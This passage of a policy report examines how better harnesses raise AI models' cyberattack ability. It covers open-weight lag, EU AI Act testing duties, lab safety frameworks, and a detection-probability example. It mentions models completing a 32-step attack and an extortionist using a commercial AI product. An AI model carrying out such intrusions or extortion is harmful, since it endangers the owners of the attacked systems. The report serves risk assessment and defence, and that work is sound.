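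The estimate came too early to show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 has since completed the 32-step attack, which suggests that they might, although it succeeded less often than Mythos Preview did. Kimi K3's developer had announced that it would release the model's files at the end of July.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models and attackers don't yet have something similar without safeguards. Better harnesses could shorten this period. If a new harness improves an open-weight model as much as a few months of progress in models would, attackers will reach a given level of ability a few months sooner. Defenders gain from the same harness, but many take months to install available patches.

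### What rules and company policies require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this. Its AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, including adjusting its scaffolding, tools and test-time compute. Tests must at least match what the attackers in a given risk scenario could build and the harnesses the company expects people to use. A company worried about a foreign intelligence service therefore has to test with a better harness than one worried about amateurs.

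The chapter also requires a safety margin for incomplete tests and improvements made after testing, but doesn't set its size. Companies must monitor their models after release and update their risk reports if a change in tools, computing or the surrounding system seriously undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. They must normally also update the reports for their most capable models every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

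It is less clear whether the rules reach a moderately capable model that becomes dangerous in a new harness. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. But the experts who led drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they want the Commission to enforce it only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. For now, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, which should keep many older models within the rules. The drafters want that threshold updated, and a higher one could exclude these older models.

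OpenAI's policies address later improvement most directly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites progress in scaffolding as a reason to treat a one-time test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes similar wording from OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The earlier framework also defines part of its highest cyber threshold by what a "tool-augmented model" can do, so testing the model without tools could not settle whether it had reached that threshold.

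OpenAI also applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This approach does not require a numerical margin, but the company must still judge how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability.

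The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no specific requirement for the harness used in tests. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publishing a report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, which gives it a regular occasion to consider new harnesses. A significantly more capable or riskier model can trigger a separate analysis between reports, but the policy doesn't list a better harness for an existing model as a trigger. The longest interval between reports, six months, is about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to trying to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build.

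### The case against assuming the best possible harness

A developer that assumes the best conceivable harness will probably overestimate the danger. METR gained only 8 points from months of development, and later found that commercial harnesses added little to its own. The largest reported gains for each part of a harness overlap, so adding them up would give a total that nobody has achieved. Real attackers also don't always use the best set-up, and the extortionist of 2025 used an ordinary commercial product with a file of instructions.

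Overestimating a model's danger also does harm, because if a company withholds a model over what the model might do with some future harness, defenders lose a tool for finding and repairing flaws. The EU code's minimum, which is to match the harnesses plausible attackers could build, is a sensible compromise. But it needs regular revision, because automatic improvement is letting people get good harnesses they could not have built themselves.

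A different objection is that judging how dangerous a model is matters less than controlling its use. The developer of a closed model can limit risky work to users it has checked, screen requests and ban accounts, whatever harness a customer has built. For example, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, better than testing before release. The owners of systems under attack can also narrow permissions and expire old credentials without knowing anything about the attacker's model.

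Stronger defences help, but better detection alone may not make up for a better harness. Suppose a new harness raises an attacker's success rate from 5 to 30 per cent per attempt, against a defender who notices a fifth of failed attempts. By the earlier detection formula, the attacker's chance of getting in before being noticed rises from 21 to 68 per cent. If the defender then improves to noticing three-fifths of failures, the chance falls to 42 per cent. Even if the defender notices every failure, it is still 30 per cent, because the first attempt may succeed. To get below that, the defender has to make each attempt less likely to work, by repairing flaws and limiting what a stolen credential gives access to.

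Even a developer that can control access to its models needs some estimate of their danger to decide which to restrict and how tightly. Access controls make a wrong estimate easier to correct. If a new harness pushes a closed model over a danger threshold, the developer can tighten access as soon as it finds out. With an open-weight model, only tests done before release can change the decision. The case for a generous safety margin is therefore strongest for open-weight models, unless an equally capable model is already public, since holding back another would then achieve little.
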